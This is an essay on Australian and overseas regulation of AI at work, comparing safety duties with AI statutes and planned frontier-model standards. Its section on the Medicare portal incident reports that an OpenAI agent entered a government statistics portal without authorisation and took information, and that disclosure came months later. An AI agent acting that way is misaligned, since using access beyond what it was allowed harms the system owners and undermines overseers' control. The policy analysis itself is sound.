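The government's broader policy had also begun to change. In July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards, with legislation expected in early 2027. The law firm Baker McKenzie described this as a shift away from the December plan. At that stage, the standards mainly concerned data centres, copyright and responsible use. Rules on the safety of the most advanced models came later, after an incident that the government did not yet know about in July.

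### The Medicare portal incident

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and took information without authorisation. So (2026) reports in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* that OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it emailed a generic public inbox. The company apologised for the breach and its response. Albanese described the direct effects as minor. McGuirk (2026) reports in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law.

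Safety law almost certainly did not cover it. Developers are usually protected because another business deployed their model, but OpenAI appears to have been running this agent itself. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that staff could now stop training if a model used the internet in a way it should not. A company that runs an agent is conducting a business, so it could owe a duty to other people whom its work endangers, whether or not software counts as plant.

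But the loss of statistics put nobody's health at risk. The three-month delay would not have breached safety law either, because Australian businesses must notify the safety regulator only of deaths, serious injuries and illnesses, and certain dangerous incidents.

If the agent had instead disabled a hospital's system for ordering blood, the duty to other persons could apply, and a regulator could argue that it was reasonably practicable to keep the agent off the open internet during training. The regulator would still have to show that an Australian state's law covered a training run overseas, and then obtain the evidence. Above all, it would be acting after the event, because an inspector in Sydney has no practical way to examine a training run in another country beforehand.

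On 10 November the government announced a regulator for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. So lists six obligations that the planned standards would place on AI companies:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and reduce serious risks from their models
- notify the government of incidents
- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish safety and security frameworks
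- adapt as the standards change

The AI Safety Institute would carry out the assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review of the incident. One was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent.

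Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney expects civil penalties to be more useful than the new offence. In Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*, he compares the approach to workplace safety law, in which unreasonable conduct leads to a civil penalty and recklessness can lead to criminal charges. Safety law is stricter than this comparison suggests, because a business that breaches its main safety duty commits a crime even without being reckless.

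The proposed offence also differs from a safety duty because it would apply only once a model had done something harmful, whereas a safety regulator can prosecute a business for exposing people to a risk. Michael Duffy of Monash University warned that it would be difficult to prove fault and to establish which harms were foreseeable. Obligations such as allowing an independent assessment avoid much of this difficulty, since a regulator can easily tell whether a company allowed the assessment.

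### The laws side by side

| Law | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Before or after deployment | Who checks | Maximum penalty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian safety duties | Almost every business; less certain for developers | A risk to health or safety from work | Both, but mostly in use | Inspectors, worker representatives and union permit holders | In New South Wales, $11.15 million for a company, or $20 million for industrial manslaughter; prison for some individuals | Yes, except the New South Wales provisions on digital work systems |
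| EU AI Act, employment systems | Providers and deployers | An AI system intended for hiring or managing people | Both | The provider before sale, national authorities afterwards | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, emotion recognition ban | Sellers and employers | Inferring emotions at work | Both | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Since February 2025 |
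| Illinois Human Rights Act, AI provisions | Employers | AI that has a discriminatory effect, or use without notice | In use | State human rights department and courts | Mainly compensation and orders to change practices | Since January 2026 |
| Australian digital duty of care | Online services, including chatbots | Risks of serious harm to users | Mostly in use | eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator | 5% of global revenue | Passed in November 2026 |
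| Planned Australian frontier standards | Developers of the most capable models | Developing or deploying such a model | Both | New regulator and AI Safety Institute | Not yet set | No; bill expected in early 2027 |

Which law carries the higher maximum penalty depends on the size of the company. For a company with $40 billion in worldwide revenue, the maximum under the digital duty would be $2 billion, or 5% of revenue, while the ordinary maximum under New South Wales safety law would be about 0.03%. For a European home care provider with a turnover of €4 million, the maximum for breaching the AI Act's high-risk rules would be €120,000, well below the New South Wales maximum, because the Act applies the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover to small businesses. Actual fines in safety cases are usually far below the maximum, as in the Court Services Victoria case.

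The digital duty is also meant to let people sue when a platform's design or operation harms them, according to *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026). Under safety law, workers normally cannot sue a business simply for breaching its duty, and have to use negligence law or claim workers' compensation.

### The case for relying on existing duties

The Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent economic adviser, argued in its 2025 inquiry into data and digital technology that AI-specific regulation should be a last resort. It wanted the government to look for gaps in existing laws first, and to pause work on the mandatory guardrails until it had done so. The Business Council of Australia has also favoured adapting existing laws over passing a separate AI statute. This preference seems to have limits, since the council accepts that safety law applies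 to AI but opposes some new ways of enforcing it, such as union access in New South Wales.

The simplest argument for this position is that an inspector can already order a warehouse to lower its target, without waiting for a new regulator or technical standard. The European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules partly because the standards meant to help companies comply were not ready. The Robens committee had a similar concern about detailed rules.

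The delay to New South Wales's own AI provisions weakens this argument only slightly, because the general duty still applies there.

A safety duty also applies however a system is used, while an AI statute usually covers only certain categories of use. The delivery company's agent assigned a driver a sixth consecutive night shift and postponed a brake inspection. The AI Act's employment category might cover the shift, if the agent chose the driver based on past behaviour. It would probably not cover the brake inspection, because postponing it does not involve recruiting people, evaluating them or assigning them work. Under a safety duty, the company has to control both risks, even though the law's drafters did not foresee either.

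Frontier standards would leave even more out. Most workers are managed by ordinary rostering and monitoring software, which does not need a frontier model. Angela Colantuono, who runs the software company SAP's business in Australia and New Zealand, told Dynamic Business that the debate about frontier models had "consumed most of the oxygen". She expects the rules to matter most for the AI already running inside businesses and government agencies. But the government has described the standards as applying to frontier companies, so a business that uses an older system to set dangerous shifts would have no new obligation under them.

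### The case for AI statutes

Developers know things about their models that employers cannot find out. The prime minister's department's review of the Medicare breach, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, concludes that developers have the "greatest visibility" of what their models can do and how they behave. A law that acts mainly on deployers therefore puts much of the burden on businesses that have less information. The review also predicts more incidents and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have revealed comparable ones outside Australia.

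Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly found in September 2026 that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever can best prevent the harm. Robens used much the same reasoning to place the main responsibility on those who create the risks. In 1972 those were usually employers, but when a general-purpose model has a fault, the developer created the risk.

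*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in regulation that a law on advanced AI would need to fill, including access to models, safety evidence before release, incident reporting and a power to stop. British safety inspectors already have some comparable powers, since they can enter workplaces and stop dangerous activities there. But they have no established way to demand evidence about a model before its developer releases it, or to stop the release.

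Testing before release matters most when a fault is hard to notice in use. Warehouse workers can tell when a pick rate is too high, but a hospital might not notice that a model recommends the wrong dose for one patient in 10,000. If 100 hospitals each used the model for 1,000 prescriptions a week, about ten patients a week could receive a wrong recommendation. A developer that tested a million cases before release would expect to find about 100 errors, and could then fix the model for all the hospitals at once.

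AI statutes can also protect people who are not in the workplace. Suppose an employer's screening software rejects a qualified applicant because of a gap in their work history caused by illness. Safety law offers the applicant little protection, because they never become a worker and the rejection may not endanger their health. The AI Act's high-risk rules will cover the software, and discrimination law may cover the decision.

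The ACTU supports stronger safety law and does not think existing workplace rules are enough. *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry* (Sugue, 2026) reports that ACTU secretary Melissa Donnelly called for a regulator with enforcement powers over AI at work. Her concerns included job losses, surveillance, and employers using people's work to train AI without proper consent. The safety duty covers surveillance that may harm health, but it does not require a company to get a designer's consent before training a model on their drawings.

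Donnelly also criticised National Australia Bank for cutting 2,500 jobs without telling the union whether AI was a reason. The bank's chief executive later denied that the cuts were connected to AI. An AI statute would not necessarily settle such a dispute. The EU Act requires employers to tell workers when they will be subject to a high-risk system, but not to say whether a chatbot is the reason for a redundancy.

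### Where the laws overlap or conflict

For people at work, safety duties and AI-specific statutes are mostly complementary. The instructions for use that the AI Act requires would give an employer much of the information it needs for its own risk assessment. In the warehouse example, they might state that the provider had never tested the software with loads above ten kilograms. The employer could then no longer plausibly claim ignorance, and its safety duty would require it to act on the warning.

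The Act's logging rules would also fill a gap in safety law, which does not expressly require a record of what an AI agent did. If the agent was a high-risk system, an inspector investigating its rosters would have at least six months of logs.

Some of the compliance work overlaps. A European employer may have to assess the same software under both safety law and data protection law, then monitor it under the AI Act. A single document could cover most of this if it addressed injuries, privacy and discrimination separately. Australia risks duplicating an existing legal duty with a weaker commitment. In November 2026 a federal parliamentary committee recommended that the government encourage earlier consultation with workers before AI tools go live, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The law already requires Australian businesses to consult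 workers where a tool may affect health and safety.

Real conflicts are less common, but one can arise over stress. A safety duty requires an employer to look for psychosocial hazards, and a supplier might offer a camera that detects stress in workers' faces. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work has an exception for safety, but the European Commission interprets it narrowly in its guidelines and does not allow general monitoring of stress at work. The employer can comply with both laws by asking workers about their stress, which is also less likely to make it worse. The ban does not cover a camera that detects drowsy drivers, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion.

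To comply with the AI Act's human oversight requirements, a hospital might rely on a pharmacist who has to review 400 of an agent's prescription changes in a shift. The Act requires the hospital to give overseers the necessary training, authority and support, but it does not limit how much they review. The hospital's safety duty covers that workload.

Employers may also wrongly treat a provider's declaration of compliance as proof that their own workplace is safe. The AI Act leaves a deployer's other legal obligations in place, so the declaration would be no defence to a breach of the Framework Directive. The declaration describes the product, so an inspector would still need to know what target the warehouse chose, whether the pickers could take their breaks, and how many had hurt their backs.
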